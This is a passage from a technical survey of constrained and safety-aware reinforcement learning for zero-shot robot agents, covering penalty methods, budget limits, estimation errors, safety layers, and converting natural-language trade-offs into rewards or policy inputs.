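The procedure also has no natural stopping point. If step 4 changes k in proportion to the gap between cost and budget, k rises while the robot uses the bay freely and falls by the same amount while the robot stays out, so k keeps crossing 1. A user who stops after a fixed number of steps gets whichever policy came last.

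If only the average matters, the user can toss a coin before each run to choose between the two policies. This averages 7 deliveries and 3 minutes, which is better than the sparing policy's 6 deliveries. No policy that averages 3 minutes or less can do better, because for any penalty of k per minute, its average reward is at most the highest penalised score plus k·b. With k = 1, this limit is 4 + 3 = 7. An exact agent can calculate the limit for any k, so a user who settles for another policy knows the most reward they could be giving up.

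However, the coin toss breaks the 3-minute budget on half of all runs, while the sparing policy always stays within it. For a manager whose limit applies to every run, the sparing policy is the best of the three. A limit on the average only loosely restricts single runs. A run can't use less than zero minutes, so if the average is 3 minutes, at most half of the runs can use 6 minutes or more. The coin toss reaches that maximum.

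The user could find the sparing policy by filtering candidates as for a strict priority, but discarding those whose estimated average time in the bay is above 3 minutes. As with route 4 in the lamp example, a reward other than a weighted sum would have to produce the policy first. The filter also uses only averages, so it can't distinguish a policy that always spends 3 minutes in the bay from one that spends 6 minutes there on half of its runs and none on the rest.

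Another approach determines which actions an agent can still take within its budget. Reachability analysis computes the set of states and actions from which an agent can remain safe indefinitely. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends this idea to cumulative costs by making the set depend on a budget. Its agent learns from a fixed dataset without a Lagrange multiplier, avoiding the instability that can arise when training adjusts a policy and a penalty against each other. It matched or outperformed existing methods on standard benchmarks and a maritime navigation task while maintaining safety. To use the same idea with a frozen FB agent, designers would probably have to include the remaining budget in the state before pretraining.

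### Errors that come from pretraining

The penalty method needs an accurate z_c, and hazards are often rare in the training data. Suppose 1 state in 10,000 is hazardous and the agent estimates z_c from 10,000 sampled states. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no hazards. In that case, z_c is zero, every policy has an estimated cost of zero, and changing k has no effect. With 100,000 samples, the agent would typically find about 10 hazardous states, but the error in the estimated cost would still be around a third.

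A user who can identify the hazard state h could use B(h) instead of sampling. This gives z_c the right direction, and adjusting k makes up for its unknown length. But the cost estimate in step 3 also needs ρ(h), the share of the data in that state. Without it, the user can penalise the hazard but can't tell whether the robot stays within the budget.

Careful data collection makes the problem worse, because a dataset without accidents contains no examples of what to avoid. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* studies agents that have only safe data, or safe data plus at most 100 unsafe transitions. It supplies the missing information by describing the constraint in ordinary language.

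Even with plenty of data, the embedding can fail to fully separate a hazard from neighbouring positions. Suppose the true cost is 1 in the hazard and 0 elsewhere, but the features can only represent it as 0.4 in the hazard and 0.3 in each neighbouring position. Ignoring discounting, a route with one step beside the hazard, one in it and one beside it again has an estimated cost of 1.0, while a safe route with five steps beside the hazard has an estimated cost of 1.5. If the routes are otherwise equal, the agent crosses the hazard at every positive k, and raising k strengthens that preference.

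Actions missing from the data cause further errors. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that FB agents overestimate the value of such actions, and that their value estimates rise as datasets become smaller or poorer, even when the resulting policies perform badly. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward action from a maze dataset and asked for policies to reach two targets. The FB agent reached neither, while a conservative version, which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data, reached both.

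When the reward includes a penalty, overestimating an action's value can mean underestimating its cost, so an untried shortcut may look safe. Jeen's correction should make the agent less likely to take it. But lowering an action's total value doesn't necessarily raise its separate cost estimate, which the user compares with the budget.

The model that proposes each policy also estimates its cost, so a search tends to select policies whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose 100 candidates each have a true cost of 4, the budget is 3, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each candidate has a 2.3% chance of appearing to keep the budget, but there is a 90% chance that at least one will. If the user picks one that does, the robot will break the budget. A safety margin reduces this risk, and so does checking the selected policy with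 a separate model or in a simulator. To be 95% confident that the chance of entering a hazard is below 1% per run, the user needs about 300 runs in which the robot never enters one.

### Constraints on FB agents so far

Bagatella and colleagues ran the closest published tests of constrained FB agents, including constraints among the general utilities they used for Soft FB. They handled the constraints with the same random search over embeddings as their other objectives and didn't adjust a penalty.

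In a simple world where the agent picks a point and stays there, the task was to spend as much time as possible near a target, but less than 90% of the total. A policy that always goes to the target breaks the limit, and one that never goes there gets no reward, so the agent has to choose at random. Soft FB scored 0.65 when a separately trained generative model estimated occupancy, and 0.00 when it used its own FᵀB estimates. Ordinary FB scored 0.00 with both. The 0.65 had an uncertainty of ±0.52 over three training runs, so performance probably varied widely between them.

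These tests also show that an agent's estimates of its own policies' performance can be unreliable. On this task, the rank correlation between estimated and actual performance was 0.13 for ordinary FB and 0.40 for Soft FB when the estimates came from FᵀB. With a separate model, the correlations rose to 0.76 and 0.96. A user who checks a budget with FᵀB alone, as in step 3 of the penalty method, could therefore be badly misled.

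On four more complex simulated robots, the task was to move quickly in one direction but spend at least some time moving the other way. With separate models, the scores of FB and Soft FB overlapped on all four robots. On three, both also overlapped with the score of a randomly picked FB policy. The constraint is artificial, and breaking it isn't dangerous. Bagatella and colleagues report overall scores rather than how often the selected policies violated the constraint. There appear to be no published tests of an FB agent with a limit on entering hazards, so nobody knows how often the penalty method would fail in practice.

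### Constrained transfer with successor features

Successor features have been used with constraints for longer. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps a library of policies from earlier tasks and uses the same successor features to estimate both reward and cost. For a new task, the agent combines the stored policies in the usual way, but their scores include a penalty for cost.

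To find the penalty, the agent starts at zero and picks the stored policy with the best penalised score. It raises the penalty if that policy breaks the limit, lowers it if the policy stays below the limit, and repeats this with smaller steps each time. Feng and colleagues point out that the usual theory fails for a finite library, because of gaps like the one between using the bay freely and staying out. They therefore allow mixtures of the stored policies when they calculate the penalty, and prove that it converges to the best value for those mixtures. The robot still follows the highest-scoring actions rather than the mixture, so it may end up on one side of the gap.

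They also bound how far the new policy's penalised score can fall below the optimum. The bound grows with the error in the penalty and with the differences between the old tasks and the new one. It doesn't separately limit the cost, so a policy could have a good penalised score and still exceed the budget.

The experiments used three environments:

- In a grid with four rooms, the agent learned 128 tasks in a row, each with different values for the objects it could collect and with traps to avoid.
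- A simulated arm learned to reach four targets, and Feng and colleagues then tested it on eight others, with unsafe regions around some of them.
- A wheeled robot had to reach a goal and could earn extra reward from two buttons, one of which was inside a trap.

The constrained agent, which estimated the penalty, generally had the fewest failures. Agents that ignored the constraint or simply added the cost to the reward failed more often, as did the constrained agent when it updated its estimate less often during a run. Most of the remaining failures came from the random exploration it used to learn. When Feng and colleagues turned exploration off after the 64th grid task, the number of failures almost stopped rising. Two methods that learned each task from scratch did poorly. On the arm, one of them needed about 350,000 steps to find a safe policy, but each task allowed only 100,000.

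A constraint also lets an agent avoid bad surprises without avoiding good ones. In another version of the grid, some objects gave a positive reward only 5% of the time. Gimelfarb and colleagues' risk-aware agent left these objects alone because it penalises any variance in its return. The constrained agent collected them because they had no effect on its cost. When the traps were only occasionally dangerous, the two agents were about equally safe.

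The method has limits as a model for zero-shot agents. The agent keeps learning during each new task. It also chooses from a fixed list of actions, so Feng and colleagues had to divide the robots' continuous movements into a few options. As the agent moves, it recalculates the penalty without subtracting what it has already used from the threshold, so a robot that has used its 3 minutes in the bay could plan as if it had 3 more.

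*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observed that most work on successor features transferred policies between tasks with different rewards but not different conditions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) addresses this by modelling costs separately from rewards. When the constraint changes, the agent keeps what it has learned about reachability and learns only a new cost function, which is much easier than relearning a whole policy.

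### Goals with areas to avoid

Goal-conditioned agents need a second input if the user wants to specify what to avoid. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods for learning safe behaviour from recorded data don't let the user change the region to avoid. Hindsight relabelling can provide training examples for this, since any run that reached goal g without entering region H can be labelled as reaching g while avoiding H. As with goal sets, a run along a ledge that avoided falling only by luck still counts as a success.

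An agent may need to avoid both hazards and states from which it can no longer avoid a hazard, such as driving towards a wall too fast to prevent a crash. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) studies environments with such "unviable" states. It pairs a goal-conditioned policy with a separate safety policy, which learns from estimates of the worst outcomes instead of the average.

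Designers can also put a safety layer between a pretrained policy and the robot's motors. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) adds a layer that keeps the robot's movements within stated constraints, whatever the policy proposes. The layer needs a model of the robot and constraints written as smooth functions. The edges of the robot's workspace are easy to write this way, but every way to damage a lamp is much harder. The survey *Physical AI* says such methods can enforce safety during both training and use, but their guarantees hold only if the model of the dynamics is valid and the enforcement never lapses. These conditions are especially hard to meet when a robot handles objects, because contact forces are hard to model. The survey contrasts these methods with limits on expected cost, which can't certify any individual action.

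A safety layer can block a frozen policy's actions, but it doesn't help the policy plan. If the planned route goes through the loading bay and the layer blocks the robot at the entrance, the robot may stand there indefinitely because the policy keeps proposing the same step. Adding a penalty for the bay to the reward embedding would encourage the policy to take another route, and the layer could still stop the robot at the entrance if the embedding didn't represent the bay's boundary precisely.

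## Stating trade-offs in natural language

A user can state trade-offs without writing a reward function, for example by asking a robot to "bring the cup quickly, but spilling is worse than being late, and never cross the wet floor". This request contains a goal, a preference for speed, a ranking of two failures and a constraint. How much of the request affects the robot's behaviour depends on how the system converts it before passing it to the policy.

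Suppose the robot can bring the cup in four ways:

| Option | Time | Chance of a spill | Best if a spill is as bad as a delay of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut across the wet floor | 20 seconds | 1% | (Forbidden) |
| Brisk walk round it | 30 seconds | 10% | Up to 333 seconds |
| Careful walk round it | 60 seconds | 1% | 333 to 24,000 seconds |
| Very slow walk round it | 180 seconds | 0.5% | More than 24,000 seconds |

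The ban excludes the short cut, but the rest of the request doesn't determine which remaining option is best. If "late" means a minute late, the user considers a spill worse than a 60-second delay. That is true both of someone who would wait up to five minutes to prevent a spill and of someone who would wait up to ten, but the first should get the brisk walk and the second the careful one. If the user meant that preventing a spill has strict priority, the robot should walk very slowly.

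A system can pass the request to the policy by four routes, and each can lose parts of it at a different step.

| Route | What the sentence becomes | Where weights, order or limits can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A state or image to reach | When the system reduces the request to a final scene |
| Imagined behaviour | A video to imitate | When the system generates one video, and when it averages the frames |
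| Reward | Code that scores states, and then an embedding | When a language model chooses the numbers, and when the agent embeds the reward |
| Direct input | An input to the policy network | During training, if the instructions never taught the distinction |

### A target state or image

On the target route, the system turns the request into a picture of a full cup on the user's desk, and a goal-conditioned policy pursues it. The picture captures part of the concern about spilling, because a half-empty cup doesn't match it. But the discount factor, not the user, determines how delay is weighed against spilling. With γ = 0.99 per second, the short cut scores 0.81, the brisk walk 0.67 and the careful walk 0.54.

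The robot crosses the wet floor because the final scene looks the same whichever route it takes. Without the shortcut, it would walk briskly, and it would switch to the careful walk only if γ were above about 0.9968.

Exclusions are also hard to show in pictures. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which image-editing models struggled to remove or leave out what the instruction excluded. Some requests are hard to express as any kind of target. *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tipping a box onto another face, where the contact between robot and box matters and a suitable target can be hard to design.

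### An imagined behaviour

A video can show the journey as well as the destination. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, use one to connect language to an FB agent without any labelled examples of instructions:

1. A video model generates a short clip from the sentence.
2. For each frame, the system searches the agent's past experience for the most similar image, comparing a few frames at a time so that the match reflects movement as well as pose.
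3. The system averages the agent's features over the states it found. This average is the embedding z, and the agent follows π_z.

*RLZero* tested its method on 25 instructions for four simulated bodies, such as "walk like a human" and "handstand", with five seeds each. A multimodal language model compared each result with that of a baseline policy trained on rewards from an image-and-text model. *RLZero* won 83.2% of these comparisons. GenRL, which trains a new policy for each instruction inside a learned model of the environment, won 76.8%. *RLZero* took about 25 seconds per instruction, while GenRL took three to five hours. In earlier studies, the multimodal model agreed with human preferences at most 79.3% of the time, so it is an imperfect substitute for human judges.

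One clip can show the style of movement these instructions describe, but not a trade-off. A clip of a robot carefully carrying a full cup around a puddle could reflect a user's willingness to wait either six minutes or six hours to prevent a spill. It also shows only one run, so it can't distinguish a 1% chance of spilling from a 10% chance.

The averaging in step 3 loses more. It discards the order of the frames, so a clip of the robot picking up the cup and then delivering it gives the same z as the clip in reverse. It also weakens the ban. Averaging the features amounts to rewarding each state according to how much more often it occurs in the clip than in the agent's data. A state that never occurs in the clip gets a reward of 0, whether it is the wet floor or harmless carpet. By crossing the wet floor, the robot then gives up only the reward it could have collected elsewhere, so it may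 take that short cut if it reaches the desk sooner.

Sikchi and colleagues also tried the logarithm of that ratio, which heavily penalizes absent states. This would keep the robot off the wet floor, but it would discourage a harmless detour around a chair just as strongly. The two versions performed almost identically in their tests, so they kept the simpler one. However, none of their instructions included a prohibition.

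The generated video lets the user check for problems before the robot moves. Sikchi and colleagues found that failures were often visible in the video or in the matched states, for example when a cluttered background caused errors in the image search. They also trained a small network to map language directly to z without a video. This removes the preview, and the win rate on the walking robot fell from 91.4% to 65.7%.

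### A reward or cost function

Researchers have developed several ways to turn sentences into rewards and costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020) pairs each written constraint with a cost function and a limit on the total cost. *Text2Reward* (2023) uses a language model to write reward code from a task description, and trains a policy on that reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) converts each constraint into a cost of 0 or 1 per step. A yes-or-no cost suits a rule like "never cross the wet floor", but it doesn't measure how much worse a spill is than a delay.

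Reward code can express a trade-off in numbers, but someone has to choose them. In an example from *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues), a user watches a robot and says, "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." The language model responds with code that subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed exceeds 0.02, although the user mentioned neither number.

A model can also add a preference that nobody asked for. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a walking robot that peaked at a speed of 1 metre per second and a height of 1.2 metres. The reward penalised walking faster or standing taller, although neither counted as a mistake in the task.

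The same thing can happen with the cup. Suppose the language model subtracts 1 for each second and 100 for a spill. The brisk walk costs 40 and the careful walk 61, so the robot walks briskly. If the user would have waited 600 seconds to prevent a spill, the true costs are 90 and 66, and the careful walk is better. The user can see the brisk walk but not the penalty of 100 that led to it. An advantage over a number hidden in a network is that the user could find this one in the code, but only if they can read code and know what to look for.

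When a language model turns a sentence into a reward for an FB agent, the agent's limits still apply. The sentence affects the policy only through the reward embedding z, so two sentences that lead to the same z produce the same behaviour, even if they mean different things. The code the model writes defines a single Markov reward, which can't rank policies by a strict priority or an average budget. And if the agent's features don't distinguish wet floor from dry, a penalty for wet floor can't make the robot avoid it.

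This problem has already come up with BFM-Zero. Xu and colleagues point out that it observes only the robot's body, so rewards that differ only in where an object should go can produce the same behaviour. A language model could write a sensible penalty for spilling, but BFM-Zero could not represent the contents of the cup. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes more generally that precise reward code can still be misaligned when the available variables miss something important about the task.

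Xu and colleagues gave BFM-Zero's networks information about objects and trained the new parts on recordings of people handling things. A language model then writes a reward program for the frozen agent, divided into stages that each have their own reward and a condition for moving on to the next. After each round of simulated trials, the language model revises the stages, and a numerical optimiser tunes the weights and thresholds. Xu and colleagues tested the system on eight families of tasks, such as carrying a box or pushing it round an obstacle, and counted a run as successful only if it met every criterion.

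| Reward program | Success |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 8.0% |
| Written by a person, with tuned numbers | 18.0% |
| Language model's first attempt | 32.2% |
| Language model's first attempt, with tuned numbers | 34.6% |
| Revised and tuned over several rounds | 86.5% |
| Revised and tuned, but with only one stage | 44.7% |
| Revised over several rounds, but without tuned numbers | 51.6% |

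The agent was the same throughout, so it could already do much more than it did under the early rewards. The stages help partly because they give the system a memory, which a single reward lacks. A program can reward speed until the robot has the cup and a level hand afterwards, or switch to a different reward after a minute. But within each stage the agent doesn't prepare for the next one, so it may pick up the cup in a way that makes it hard to carry.

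The standard for the tuning also comes from the sentence. Before the search begins, a parser that uses a language model turns the request into a fixed list of pass-or-fail criteria. Because the list is fixed, the program writer can't make the task easier for itself, but any misreading of the request also lasts for the whole search. For the cup, the list might be "arrive within 60 seconds", "spill nothing" and "stay off the wet floor". A run that spills and a run that arrives late each fail one criterion, so the list doesn't show that spilling is worse.

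The embedding can also alter the weights. Xu and colleagues weight each state's features in proportion to r·exp(βr), where r is the state's reward, instead of r alone. This emphasises high-reward states. With β = 2, a state with a reward of 1 counts 5.4 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5, rather than twice as much. This may well help the agent identify the task, but someone who specified that one spill is as bad as 600 seconds would no longer get exactly that trade-off.

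### Language as a direct input

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a sentence and outputs movements. It doesn't first convert the sentence into a goal image or reward, so no part of the request can be lost in that step, but the network must have learned how each phrase should change its movements. VLAs learn mainly from demonstrations labelled with instructions. If the demonstrations labelled "bring the cup quickly" look the same as those labelled "bring the cup", training doesn't teach the network to respond to "quickly". The language model inside a VLA has learned the word's meaning in its own pretraining, and the VLA could in principle apply this to movement. Two sets of tests from October 2026 suggest that this seldom happens without further training.

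In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it. They collected simulated runs in which a robot arm failed, and a separate model watched each run and wrote a correction. They repeated each run in three ways: with a new random seed and no correction, with the correction, and with a correction giving the opposite advice.

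| Models | Failed runs | Recovered with a new seed | With the correction | With the reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The low rate with corrections may be partly due to the seed, since those runs reused one that had already led to failure. The comparison with reversed advice avoids this problem, and it showed no statistically significant difference for any of the five models. Advice during a run didn't help either. Success fell by 12 to 17 percentage points when a second model added an instruction at every check.

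Park and colleagues suspect that models ignore parts of an instruction because of their training data. A typical demonstration has one instruction for the whole run, so the network can use it just to identify the task and rely on the camera for everything else. They relabelled the same demonstrations with descriptions of the movement in each segment. After training on these, the robot moved in the direction given by a correction in about 84% of runs, compared with about 53% before (chance is 50%). Task success didn't consistently improve. They then built tasks that a robot can complete only by following the "how" part of the instruction, such as taking a stated path round a transparent barrier, which is similar to being asked to go round a wet floor. None of the models did so reliably, including those trained with the new labels.

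Li and colleagues tested instructions that contain an exclusion, such as "give me a tool, except the knife". When they trained π0.5, a widely used VLA, on ordinary instructions only, it succeeded in simulation on 92.8% of ordinary instructions and 2.6% of those with an exclusion. Adding demonstrations of exclusions to the training raised success on instructions with an exclusion to 88.6%, so the network could represent the distinction once its training included it.

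Their method, NegaAlign, needs no new demonstrations. It trains a small set of added layers to treat a sentence with an exclusion like an ordinary instruction that satisfies it, so "any food except the chips" is treated much like "the hamburger". Its success rate in simulation was 88.5% after about five hours of training, compared with 180 hours for the extra demonstrations. Having a separate language model rewrite each sentence as an ordinary instruction achieved only 55.7% in simulation. On a physical arm, NegaAlign raised success on exclusions from 12.4% to 88.8% over 250 trials.

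These exclusions mostly concern which object to pick or where to put it, so an ordinary instruction could replace each one. An instruction could replace "Never cross the wet floor" only if the robot has already learned to take the detour on request. No instruction is equivalent to "Spilling is worse than being late", because it compares two outcomes the user doesn't want. Li and colleagues also adapted the model to a known set of exclusions, so their results don't show that it would understand an unfamiliar one.

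Other recent benchmarks measure whether VLAs act safely, which is different from whether they follow stated limits. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that 15 policies with success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks still behaved unsafely in 18 to 28% of runs, for instance by disturbing nearby objects. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) monitors forbidden zones, signs of spilling and the order of actions in 66 scenarios. Changes to the scene or the camera image reduced safety far more than ordinary changes in wording did. This could be because the policies understood the reworded instructions or because they made little use of the wording.

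In a more direct test, researchers would tell the same robot "spilling is worse than being late" on some runs and "being late is worse than spilling" on others, then compare its speed and spill rate. There appear to be no published results from such a test, so it is unclear whether current VLAs would respond to the difference.

### Finding the missing numbers

Despite these losses, language lets people state a complicated wish in a few words and change it when they see the result, which none of the mathematical forms allow. One user in the *ROSETTA* study asked the robot to push a ball between two bins, "or pick it up if that's too hard". This request includes a fallback but leaves the system to define "too hard". Over 116 such requests, many building on or contradicting earlier ones, users were satisfied with 86% of the results. *ROSETTA* trains new policies for each request, so the figure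 measures how well a language model can interpret wishes, not how well a frozen agent can carry them out.

A system can track its uncertainty about what a person wants instead of guessing. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) uses the example of someone who asks for a flight on a particular airline. The request reveals a preference for that airline but not whether the person minds paying more in general, and the system's estimate improves as the person makes further choices. Zero-shot agents can't use this uncertainty directly. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) explains that they assume the reward is fully known, and in effect they act on the average of the possible rewards.

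A clarifying question can therefore be worth the interruption. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to the user accepting a delay of at most 100 seconds or at most 1,100 seconds to prevent a spill. The average limit is 600 seconds, so the robot walks carefully, with an expected loss of 66 seconds. If it asked first, it would walk briskly for the first kind of user, losing 40 seconds on average, and carefully for the second, losing 71. The average loss would be 55.5 seconds, so the question is worth asking if the user would mind it less than a delay of about ten seconds.

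People may find it hard to assign a numerical penalty to a spill, but they can usually say which of two behaviours they prefer. *MAPLE* (2024) adds such comparisons to spoken instructions because language models are poorly calibrated when they set preferences by themselves. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), the user can also give a reason, such as "because it avoids collisions", which helps show which difference between the behaviours mattered. In *MAPL*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), a language model makes the comparisons instead, one objective at a time. The system must still combine the separate scores into one reward, which requires an exchange rate between the objectives.

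Comparisons suit FB agents well because each new candidate needs only a new embedding. The system could compute the embeddings for penalties of 100, 1,000 and 30,000 seconds per spill, run each in simulation, and show the user the brisk, careful and very slow walks. A user who picks the careful walk has placed their penalty between 333 and 24,000 seconds without naming a number. A few more comparisons could narrow the range if other options exist in between.

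However, video clips alone would mislead the user about risk. A clip of the brisk walk has a 90% chance of showing no spill, in which case the robot just looks faster. The system should show the spill rate over many simulated runs next to each clip. It should also show what happens when something blocks the dry route, because a user who said "never" may or may not want the robot to wait there with the cup.
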